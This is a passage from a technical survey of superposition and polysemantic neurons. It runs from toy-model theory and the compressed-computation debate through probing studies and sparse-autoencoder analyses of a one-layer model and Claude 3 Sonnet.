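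Prieto and colleagues studied this constructive interference in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), using features that stood for words and had realistic correlations. With only 200 neurons, the directions for words with related meanings clustered together. The directions for the months formed a circle, which came from the statistics of the data. Correlated features vary in fewer independent ways than there are features, and the networks used this. The limit of n/M on what a linear readout can explain does not apply to them, because it assumes that features are independent. ReLU still filtered out interference between other words in the same networks.

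This changes what counts as a good arrangement. The designed sets of directions described earlier keep every overlap as small as possible, which suits independent features. Prieto and colleagues' results suggest that clusters of related features in a language model, which would waste space by that standard, can arise because they reduce error when a layer is narrow.

### From some of the features to all of them

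The toy models of 2022 had at most a few hundred features. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) trained the same kind of network with M = 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average, and varied the number of neurons.

Narrow networks kept only some of the features. Those features had directions of length about 1, while the rest had lengths close to zero, although nothing in the data distinguished one feature from another. As Guo and colleagues widened the layer, the networks kept more features, until they kept all 10,000. The networks shared neurons between features both before and after this point, since even the narrow ones kept more features than they had neurons. The number of features kept per neuron was highest around this point.

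A network can therefore drop some features and still share neurons heavily. Sharing always helps here because the gain from adding a feature exceeds the error it introduces. Suppose a network keeps exactly n features at right angles and then adds one more, opposite an existing one. Guo and colleagues show that the gain is proportional to p and the new error to p². With p = 50/10,000 = 0.005 and their range of feature strengths, the gain is about 200 times the new error.

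The same balance limits how many features the network keeps. Dropping a feature costs the same however wide the layer is. Keeping it costs less in a wide layer, where directions overlap less, and more when many features are active. The two costs are comparable when the number of neurons is of order

k × log(M/k),

and the trained networks followed this rule as k changed. It is the same order as the number of neurons that sparse optimisation needs to recover k active features. With k = 50 and M = 10,000 the expression is about 265, to be multiplied by a constant of order one that depends on how feature strengths vary.

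The transition was gradual, although the switch with two features on one neuron was abrupt. The network still mostly either kept a given feature or dropped it, but the fraction of features it kept rose smoothly to 1. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the network kept the frequent ones first and gave them a larger fraction of a dimension. It kept the rarest ones only when the layer was wider. They studied only moderate differences in frequency and limited forms of correlation.

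### Sharing with room to spare

All these accounts attribute shared neurons to a shortage of dimensions. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature. They call this incidental polysemanticity. In a network's random initial weights, two features may by chance have their strongest weights on the same neuron, and training can then strengthen the overlap instead of removing it.

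Regularisation, a penalty added to the loss to keep weights or activations small, is one cause of this sharing. If the penalty is on the sum of the neurons' absolute activations, storing a feature of length 1 in one neuron adds 1 to the penalty, while spreading it equally over two adds 1.41. Training therefore concentrates each feature on few neurons, and the neuron that starts with the largest weight for a feature tends to end up representing it. Two features that start on the same neuron can both stay there, one with a positive weight and one with a negative weight, because a ReLU can still separate them. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect.

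Such collisions are common even in wide layers. If each of M features is assigned to one of n neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is M(M − 1)/(2n). For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about five pairs. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports that a constant fraction of these collisions results in polysemantic neurons. Adding neurons therefore makes polysemantic neurons rarer but does not quickly eliminate them.

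Whether these networks share neurons between features depends on the data. In the basic setting, each input contains a single feature, so two features on one neuron never interfere, and separating them would not lower the loss. If features often occurred together, sharing would raise the loss, and training would tend to reduce it.

Comparing performance is one way to tell the two explanations apart. Removing the sharing should raise the loss if a shortage of neurons causes it, but should raise it little or not at all if the sharing is accidental. The experiments in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) fit these predictions. They used 512 features and networks of different widths. Networks that started with negative biases ended up with more single-feature neurons than networks that started with zero biases. With more than 512 neurons, the networks that started with negative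 biases had a lower loss. With far fewer neurons than features, the more polysemantic networks did better. Lecomte and colleagues call for similar measurements in networks trained on real tasks.

### What toy models leave open about large ones

In a toy model, the researcher chooses the features, how often they occur and how much each one matters. The experiments above show that the outcome depends on all three, which are unknown for a language model. We therefore can't predict the shapes in a large network from the shapes that appear in small ones.

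Most of these networks also have a different task from a language model's. They have to reproduce every feature, and the loss penalizes a false reading on an inactive feature even if nothing would ever use that reading. A language model has to predict text, so it may drop properties of its input that don't help, as Hinton's network did with a person's sex. It also passes its activations through many further layers, which could clean up interference that a single ReLU cannot. The toy models can therefore overstate how much harm interference does or how many features are worth storing, and the size of the overstatement can't be measured from the toy models alone.

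A neuron in a large model could be polysemantic because the layer has too few dimensions, because of an accident of initialisation, or because the features lie along perpendicular directions that are rotated relative to the neurons. To decide between these explanations, researchers need to know how many features the layer represents. Guo and colleagues suggest inferring this number from how a model's loss changes with its width, but that would work only if the features of natural language behave enough like the ones in their simulated data.

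## Computing new features with shared neurons

Besides recovering values that a layer already holds, a network has to compute new features from old ones, such as "is a question in French" from "is a question" and "is in French". This is harder than storage because each neuron applies its nonlinear function to the sum of the signal and the interference. If several computations share the same neurons, their outputs also interfere, and the next layer receives the resulting errors in its input.

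For on/off features, a single neuron can compute whether two features are both active, a function called AND. The neuron outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. If only one is active but interference adds 0.3 to the sum, the neuron outputs 0.3 instead of 0.

### Absolute values on shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which ranged from −1 to 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network whose features don't share neurons needs two neurons for each feature. With three features and six neurons, the network learned this solution.

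They then trained a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, each 0.8 times as important as the last. Without sharing, 40 neurons are enough for only 20 features. When the features were dense, each neuron served one feature. When they were sparse enough, the network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features mostly served one feature each, while others served several. Many of the shared neurons had one large weight and a few small ones, so their strongest activations came from a single feature and their weaker ones from several. Comparing losses across sparsity levels doesn't measure how much sharing helped, because making features sparser also changes the task.

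Elhage and colleagues traced how the shared neurons worked in one network with only a little sharing. The main neuron gives its two features unequal weights. With their example weights, it computes h = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂), then adds ½h to the first output and 2h to the second. A second neuron inhibits the second output whenever x₁ is positive. Suppose it subtracts 5x₁. The outputs also pass through a ReLU.

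| Input | h | First output (correct value) | Second output without inhibition | Second output with inhibition (correct value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = −1 alone | 0.5 | 0.25 (0) | 1 | 1 (1) |
| x₁ = 1 alone | 2 | 1 (1) | 4 | 0 (0) |
| both | 2.5 | 1.25 (1) | 5 | 0 (1) |

With unequal weights, the second feature adds a false value of only 0.25 to the first output, compared with 1 if the weights were equal. However, the first feature adds a false value of 4 to the second output, which the second neuron cancels. Cancelling too much does little harm when x₁ is active alone, because the ReLU sets the negative result to zero. The second output is lost only when both features are active, which is rare if they are sparse.

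### All pairwise ANDs at once

Training found this circuit for a particular small task. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, instead designed a layer by hand and proved how many functions it can compute. From M on/off features, with at most k active, their layer computes the AND of every pair. One neuron per pair would take M(M − 1)/2 neurons. Their construction shares neurons as follows:

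1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1 for each.
2. Give each neuron a bias of −1 and a ReLU. It outputs 0 if none or one of its features is active, 1 if two are active, and 2 if three are.
3. To read the AND of a pair, average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both features.

For example, a network might have 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, with each neuron connected to each feature with probability 0.1. There are 499,500 pairs of features, about 50 times the number of neurons, and about 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 100 neurons connect to both features in a given pair. An input that is a French question about a dog would activate three features.

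| Pair | Active features in the pair | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| "is in French" and "mentions a dog" | 2 | 1.1 |
| "is in French" and "contains a number" | 1 | 0.2 |
| "contains a number" and "mentions a city" | 0 | 0.03 |

The neurons shared by French and dog all output at least 1, and the tenth of them that also connect to "is a question" output 2, so the average is 1.1. A neuron shared by French and number outputs something only if it also connects to dog or "is a question". Each of these adds 0.1 on average, which gives a reading of 0.2. A neuron shared by the last pair must connect to at least two of the three active features to output anything. A threshold of 0.5 separates the first reading from the others. The reading of 0.2 varies between pairs with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so false alarms are very rare.

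But if six features were active, the average reading for a pair with one active member would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and this threshold would fail. Connecting each neuron to fewer features lowers the false readings, but it leaves each pair with fewer neurons to average over, so the layer needs more neurons.

Hänni and colleagues balance these effects and find that, for a fixed k, a layer of order log⁸M/ε² neurons is enough to read every AND to within ε on every allowed input. This grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but it is large for realistic M. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸M, with base-2 logarithms, is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. With a tolerance of ε = 0.2, log⁸M/ε² is then larger than the number of pairs, 5 × 10¹¹. The theorem leaves out constant factors and describes growth for very large M, so it can't be used to estimate the size of a real layer. The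 example needed only 10,000 neurons because it had fewer features and did not have to succeed on every input.

The example also gave each feature its own input to the layer. If the features instead arrive along overlapping directions, a single set of weights can read each feature along its own direction and then apply the random connections. Each neuron then adds up the interference from all the features it connects to, so the layer has to be wider. Hänni and colleagues give two widths for this case, order √M in a theorem and order M^(2/3) in their abstract, both with additional logarithmic factors.

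They also proved that a linear readout can recover every pairwise AND from a wide enough layer with random, normally distributed weights and no biases. The readout adds the outputs of neurons whose weights from the two features have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the rest. When both features are active, weights with the same sign reinforce each other, so those neurons have larger outputs on average. Therefore, finding an AND with a linear readout in a trained network doesn't show that the network learned to compute it or that later layers use it.

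A deep network has to repeat such steps, and the errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Hänni and colleagues insert a correction layer after each computing layer to push readings back towards 0 or 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network corrected this way needs order M^(2/3) × k² neurons per layer, and twice as many layers as the circuit, to imitate a circuit of M logic gates per layer. The network may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for this result is a proof sketch with draft supporting material. In experiments on GPT-2 small, an early language model, small changes to an activation vector hardly changed the output, which Hänni and colleagues cite as weak evidence that real networks correct errors.

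Hänni and colleagues' results cover only sparse on/off features, and they consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of features in real networks are sparse.

### What the parameters have to specify

The all-pairs layer computes one fixed set of functions. A trained layer has to compute particular functions, and its parameters, meaning its weights and biases, must determine which ones. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, used this to prove a lower limit on the number of neurons. Their argument concerns a network that, with suitable parameters, can compute any ordered list of M pairwise ANDs:

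1. The architecture is fixed, so the parameters alone determine which function the network computes.
2. Two different functions need different parameters, since the same parameters always give the same outputs.
3. A list of M different ANDs can be put in M! orders. Each order is a different function, because it assigns the ANDs to different outputs. The parameters therefore need at least log₂(M!) bits, which is about M log₂ M − 1.44M.
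4. If the network has L layers of n × n weights with b bits each, its weights hold Lbn² bits. So n must be at least √(log₂(M!)/(Lb)), which is of order √(M log M) when L and b are constant.

Storage has no such requirement. By the earlier threshold rule, it takes only on the order of log M neurons when the number of active features is fixed. The table compares the two for a two-layer network with 8 bits per weight. The storage column assumes two active features and an average of 0.01 false alarms per input.

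| Features, M | Neurons that suffice to store them | Neurons needed to compute any ordered list of M ANDs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 300 | at least 1,075 |
| 1 billion | about 400 | at least 42,000 |

Storing a thousand times as many features takes about 40 per cent more neurons, but computing a thousand times as many takes about 40 times as many neurons. A layer of n neurons may be able to store exponentially many features, but a network of fixed depth and precision can compute at most on the order of n²/log n functions of this kind. The number of parameters is therefore a better guide to what the network can compute than the number of neurons alone.

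The limit holds even if the network is allowed some mistakes. Suppose it may be wrong on up to 10 per cent of inputs. Two functions that differ on more than 20 per cent of inputs still cannot share parameters, because the same outputs would be wrong on more than 10 per cent of inputs for at least one of them. Adler and Shavit show that enough such functions exist to keep the requirement at order M log M bits. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof measures errors only on inputs that activate exactly one of the listed pairs. If the inputs included every pair of features, a network that always output zero could be right on most of them when the list is short.

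The limit applies to networks that must be able to compute any member of the family. A particular function may need far fewer neurons, and a deeper network can spread the bits over more layers. If the network may produce the ANDs in any order, Adler and Shavit prove only a weaker limit, of order M bits when errors are allowed.

These conditions explain why the all-pairs layer does not violate the limit. If M input features are represented along overlapping directions, the theorem by Hänni and colleagues shows that a layer with a width of about √M, ignoring logarithms, can compute all M²/2 pairwise ANDs. That width is roughly the fourth root of the number of functions, well below the square root in Adler and Shavit's limit. But the layer always computes the same list of functions, so its parameters don't have to encode which list to compute.

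Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to their limit. When at most two features are active, it computes any chosen list of M ANDs exactly, using on the order of √M × log M neurons and a constant number of layers. Each AND gets its own random set of neurons, which may overlap with the sets for other ANDs. The network routes both input features to that set, where a bias of −1 and a ReLU leave a signal only if both are active. It then averages over the set, which weakens interference from other ANDs, and compresses the results for the next layer. This works well for features that appear in few ANDs, and the network handles features that appear in many ANDs separately.

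With k active features, the width grows by a factor of order k × 2ᵏ × log M. For ten active features, k × 2ᵏ is already about 10,000, so the design does little to explain how a real network could compute with dozens of them. However, Shi and colleagues report that small networks trained on pairwise ANDs learned to route inputs in a similar way.

### The dispute over compressed computation

Proving that suitable weights exist does not show that training will find them. Training did appear to find them in one small network. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained 50 ReLU neurons on 100 sparse features, with xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) as the target for each feature, as a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The features entered along fixed random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. A residual connection added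 the input to the neurons' output, so the neurons only had to supply the ReLU part.

Without sharing, the obvious solution is to give 50 features a neuron each and ignore the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this, and each of its neurons contributed to several features. Braun and colleagues suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparsity than they would expect from superposition, so they called it "compressed computation".

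Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. Random directions overlap slightly even in 1,000 dimensions, so the residual connection delivers each xᵢ together with some interference from the other features. To reach the target, the neurons have to remove that interference as well as compute the ReLU. They showed that this is equivalent to training a plain layer of 50 neurons on the target

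yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + Σ mᵢⱼxⱼ,

where mᵢⱼ is minus the overlap between the directions of features i and j, and the sum runs over the other features. This sum, the mixing term, was an unintended part of the task.

Bhagat and colleagues then changed the mixing term directly. Without it, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. The baseline is a loss of 0.0833 per feature, adjusted for how often features are active. An active feature is positive half the time, and its square then averages 1/3, so ignoring it adds 1/6 to the loss. The network ignores half of the features, which halves the average to 0.0833. When they removed the mixing term from a trained network and continued training, the loss immediately returned to the baseline. When they used random values of mᵢⱼ, the loss fell as the standard deviation of those values rose from 0 to about 0.03, and increased beyond that.

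The neurons' weights also lay mostly in the 50 directions in which the mixing was strongest. Bhagat and colleagues built a solution from the mixing values alone. It too beat the baseline but didn't match the trained network, so it only partly explains how the network works. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single training runs without error bars. Even so, removing the mixing is a direct test, and its result means that the original loss advantage is weak evidence of shared computation.

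*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) kept the 50 neurons and 100 features but removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(xᵢ). On average, two features were active at once. The network again computed only half of the functions when trained on the usual squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error.

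The fourth power favours this outcome because it penalises large errors more heavily than the square does. Suppose 50 features have an error of 1 and the other 50 have none. Spreading the same total squared error evenly over all 100 features gives each an error of 0.71. The sum of squares is 50 either way, but the sum of fourth powers falls from 50 to 25.

Dividing the standard deviation of the features' mean squared errors by their average measures how evenly a network spreads its error. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors. It was 0.999 for networks trained on squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for every higher exponent tested, from 2.5 to 8. It varied by at most 0.003 across random seeds. On the fourth-power loss, the solution that ignores half the features was about 28 times worse than the trained network.

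The weights followed a simple shared code. Each feature had large positive weights, averaging 0.34, to between five and seven neurons, and small negative weights, averaging −0.02, to the rest. Each neuron received large weights from 10 to 12 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the code by moving one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons. Whenever the two features had the same number of neurons, the second feature then had the largest output. So the set of active neurons identifies the feature, much as it does with the random connections of Hänni and colleagues.

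Most of the trained network can also be rebuilt from a list of which neurons each feature uses and three numbers: one weight for those neurons, one for all the others, and a scale for the readout. This simplified network had 1.13 times the trained network's loss. Replacing the learned sets of neurons with sets designed to overlap as little as possible gave about the same loss, at 1.12 times, while random sets gave 1.90 times. The amount of overlap therefore matters more than which neurons a feature uses. The trained network also reduced interference by shrinking its outputs to about 81 per cent of the correct value when a single feature was active.

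This is much better evidence of shared computation than the original loss advantage, because the target contains no mixing term and the tests examine the mechanism itself. Squared error does not always prevent such sharing, since the absolute-value networks shared neurons when trained with it. But those networks had a bias and a ReLU on each output that could remove small false values. The 50-neuron network had neither, which may be why it needed a different loss. Language models train on yet another loss, which measures how well they predict the next piece of text, so neither experiment establishes how much of a language model's computation uses shared neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a network ten times larger, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons. It too spread its error fairly evenly, with a ratio of 0.06, but they did not check whether it used the same kind of code.

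## Trained language models: the features found in their activations

When a language model has learned from ordinary text, researchers have to estimate its features from its activation vectors. The earliest evidence came from the vectors of single words, which are simpler.

### Words with several senses

"Tie" can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. Older language software gave each word one fixed vector, whichever sense a sentence used. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) argued that this vector is roughly a sum of the vectors the separate senses would have had, each weighted by that sense's share of the word's occurrences. If 70 per cent of the uses of "tie" in the text mean the clothing and 30 per cent mean a drawn match, the vector for "tie" is roughly 0.7 times the clothing vector plus 0.3 times the match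 vector.

Their argument starts from a simplified model of text, in which a topic vector drifts slowly and favours words whose vectors have a large dot product with it:

1. In this model, a word's vector is approximately a linear transformation of the average vector of the words around it. The transformation is the same for every word.
2. The average over all occurrences of "tie" is a mixture of the average for clothing and the average for matches, in proportion to how often each sense occurs.
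3. A linear transformation of a mixture is the same mixture of the transformed parts, so the word's vector is the weighted sum of the sense vectors.

To test the first step, Arora and colleagues fitted the transformation on two thirds of the words and predicted the vectors of the rest. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine of about 0.95, compared with 0.58 without the transformation. To test the conclusion, they merged pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words. With ten merged pairs, the vectors of the merged words had a cosine of about 0.9 with the predicted sums, though the relative error was about 0.3. With 30,000 pairs, the cosine fell to about 0.76. The sum is an approximation, and it is less accurate when much of the vocabulary is ambiguous.

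Finding a word's senses is harder than showing that they add up, because a vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues used the fact that different words share meanings, so the clothing direction in "tie" should also appear in "shoe" and "jacket". They searched for about 2,000 directions that could be combined, a few at a time, to build every word's vector. Word vectors typically had a few hundred dimensions, so there were more directions than dimensions. The topic of a typical passage seemed to combine three or four of these directions.

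These results support the idea that meanings are represented as directions that add together. They are weaker evidence that a shortage of neurons makes concepts share them. The derivation relies only on averaging over contexts, so the vector for "tie" would mix its senses even if there were more dimensions than words.

### How many neurons it takes to detect a property

A probe is a readout trained on labelled examples. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues limited each probe to a set number of neurons, from 256 down to 1. They probed for more than 100 properties in seven open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

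The number of neurons required depended on the property. Some of the clearest cases of neurons being shared between concepts involved phrases whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "social security". A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so it has to recognise such a phrase from two separate tokens. For each of 21 phrases, Gurnee and colleagues found many single neurons that almost perfectly distinguished it from phrases containing only one of its words. But in a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. Someone who checked only the 20 examples that activated a neuron most strongly could have missed this.

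The sum of three such neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. This works because, although each neuron also responds to other inputs, sometimes more strongly, those inputs mostly differ from one neuron to the next. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion possible pairs, but only one pair can end at any given position in a text. Such phrases are therefore extremely sparse, and sharing neurons works best when features are sparse.

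Gurnee and colleagues also examined the weights. A simple model of neurons that detect many phrases at once predicts large input weights and strongly negative biases, and they found this pattern mainly in the first quarter of the layers. This evidence is indirect, but it doesn't depend on which phrases they chose.

Other properties appeared to have neurons of their own. One neuron responded to French text, and another responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed a context neuron like these at zero, the model's predictions got worse in that neuron's context and hardly changed elsewhere. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing a single neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent. In the largest, with about 524,000, it raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent. Small trained networks can also give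 important features a dimension of their own.

However, it is hard to prove that a neuron represents only one concept. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with a score above 0.95 out of 1, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which are too rare in a random sample of text to affect the score much. The French neuron also fired on French names in English sentences.

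A feature isn't necessarily in superposition just because a probe needs several neurons to detect it. Suppose a model has one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football players. A probe for living female football players would do badly with any one of these neurons and well with all three, although no neuron responds to unrelated features. Gurnee and colleagues could not always tell this case, called composition, apart from superposition.

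Larger models concentrated properties in fewer neurons on average, but this varied by property. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons, while this hardly changed for parts of speech. Some properties may even become harder to read from one neuron. For example, a large model could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, instead of one for all words in capital letters.

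Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model with one on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model can predict that token perfectly but can only assign equal probabilities to the other three, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always assigns equal probabilities to two tokens, and its average loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They concluded that changing the network's design would not produce neurons with one meaning each, and instead looked for better directions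 in an ordinary network.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits up an activation vector

A sparse autoencoder learns a list of directions, called a dictionary, without any labels. It approximates each activation vector as

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M,

where b is a constant vector, dᵢ is a direction and fᵢ is its strength on this input. An encoder computes each strength with one weighted sum followed by a ReLU:

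fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (a − b) + cᵢ).

Here M is the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. Training adjusts the directions dᵢ, the encoder weights wᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ to minimise

(squared length of the error) + λ × (sum of the strengths),

with every direction scaled to length 1. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. A larger λ means fewer active directions and a less accurate reconstruction.

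The three-neuron code from the start of the report shows why the second term matters. A French sentence about a dog produced the vector (4, 0, 0), with both features at strength 2. Strengths of 3 each for French and dog and 1 each for question and number give the same vector, because equal contributions from all four features cancel. Both descriptions have zero error, but the strengths add up to 4 in the first and 8 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which is correct.

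The encoder may still miss the exact strengths, which sparse optimisation would find. With the readout weights used earlier, the encoder gives French and dog strengths of 4/3 each, and the reconstruction is (2.67, 0, 0). Bricken and colleagues chose the encoder, although it is the weaker method, partly because it resembles what a layer of the network can do. A more powerful method might recover features that the network cannot read.

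### A one-layer model with 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 directions in detail.

One of those directions responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up only 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the training text, but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the direction was active and 98 per cent of those on which it was strongly active. The direction has weights with a magnitude of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons. The neuron whose activity matches it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Someone inspecting neurons one at a time would probably have missed this feature.

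The direction also affects the model's output. Removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When Bricken and colleagues held features at a high value as the model generated text, the text matched their interpretations of those features.

They picked this example because it was easy to check. To see how typical it was, one author rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when only their strongest activations are examined. A score above 8 meant that an item was quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant that he could not even guess what it represented. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. In a separate test, a language model read a description of each feature or neuron and judged which tokens it would make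 more likely. The model was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

To test how much of the layer the interpretable directions describe, Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. The 4,096 directions preserved 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides, and 131,072 directions preserved 94.5 per cent. The researchers warned that the remaining percentage points may take ever more features to explain.

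### Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. Many of the directions in the two larger dictionaries never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

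| Directions in the dictionary | Inactive | Active at least once | Directions for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 11 |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. A language model rated random samples of 100 features and 100 neurons, and the features were again much easier to explain than the neurons. Of the features tested, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

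Some directions were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Another responded to many kinds of programming error, including misspelled variables and division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose.

Templeton and colleagues then fixed the strength of individual features and observed the model's output. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. With the code-error feature at three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for correct code, and with the same feature at a large negative value, it gave the result that faulty code would have produced without the bug. Turning up a feature for addition made the model report that a function multiplying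 1 by 2 returned 3.

These experiments show that the directions can change the output in specific ways. They are weaker evidence of what the model normally does with those directions, because the strengths used were far outside the usual range. A direction that raises a feature's value may also differ from the one along which later layers read it, as Garg and colleagues showed.

### From directions found to features stored

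The number of features found in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet depends on the size of the dictionary used to find them, so the figure of about 12 million is not necessarily the number the model stores. For example, San Francisco had one direction in the smallest dictionary and eleven more specific ones in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Bricken and colleagues examined one case of splitting in detail in the one-layer model. The smallest dictionary had one direction for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In the dictionary with 4,096 directions, it had split into three. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits, while the third puzzled them until they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The split therefore revealed a real distinction, and the model's predictions reflected some of these differences.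 After a single digit, for example, the model gave a low probability to another digit, because two digits in a row would have formed one token.

But a dictionary can also split features that the network doesn't. The earlier code for coloured shapes has one neuron for each of four colours and four shapes, so it has eight features, eight neurons and no superposition. An autoencoder with eight directions can represent a red square exactly by giving "red" and "square" a strength of 1 each. An autoencoder with sixteen directions, one for each coloured shape, can use a single direction of length 1, halfway between "red" and "square", at a strength of √2, or 1.41. Its encoder can detect the combination by adding the two neurons, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the total strength is 2 with eight directions and 1.41 with sixteen. Training therefore favours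 the sixteen directions, which are all clearly interpretable, although the layer has only eight features.

Something similar may happen in real models. A dictionary for the one-layer model contained more than a hundred directions that mainly responded to the word "the", each in a different context. These could be separate features, or combinations of a feature for "the" with features for contexts. Bricken and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to describe such directions by a token and a context.

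The penalty can also cause absorption, in which a general direction stops responding wherever a more specific one responds. As with the red square, using one direction for the combination of Arabic script and the Arabic prefix "al-" can incur a smaller penalty than using a separate direction for each. The "Arabic script" direction then no longer needs to respond to the prefix. Bricken and colleagues observed this when their Arabic direction failed to respond to five examples of "al-" in a random sample, and another Arabic direction responded in exactly those places. A monitor that used only the main direction would have missed those five examples.

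Splitting and absorption can give a dictionary more directions than the network has features, but a dictionary can also have too few. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found directions for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest dictionary. They also checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a concept's frequency largely determined whether it had a direction. A dictionary with 12 million active directions had an even chance of including a direction for a concept that occurred about once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion active directions to have the same chance for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

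A model could represent a borough by combining other features, just as it could identify New York City by combining "large city that is not a capital" with "in New York state". The missing boroughs therefore do not show that the layer contains further directions, and the number of directions found is neither a lower nor an upper limit on the number of features stored.

Researchers disagree about how much the correct number of features matters. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the network has an ideal set of features, grouped in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary gives a useful summary of it. On this view, we don't need to know the correct number. But we do need it to say how many concepts fit into a layer, and a cluster of eleven directions for San Francisco could count as one feature or eleven.

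### Whether the directions belong to the network

Even a dictionary of the right size might contain the wrong directions. If different runs on the same data produce different directions, at least some of those directions reflect the method. Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate and inactive features.

Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two copies of their one-layer model that started from different random weights. They matched each feature with the feature in the other copy whose activity was most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched in the same way, and the Arabic features reached 0.91. Many features therefore recur, but the typical match is imperfect. The mismatch could come from differences between the models or between the dictionaries, and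 this test doesn't separate the two.

Korznikov and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious challenge. They trained sparse autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values. Shi and colleagues report that these autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Random directions are unlikely to match the network's own directions. In 1,000 dimensions, even the best of a million random directions overlaps with a given direction by only about 0.15. A high score on these evaluations therefore doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

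Earlier work contains two replies to this challenge. In one, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and trained a dictionary on the result. Many of its directions responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. So the interpretable directions in the trained model did not come from the text alone. This control answers a different objection, however, because it used a random network, whereas Korznikov and colleagues used nearly random dictionaries.

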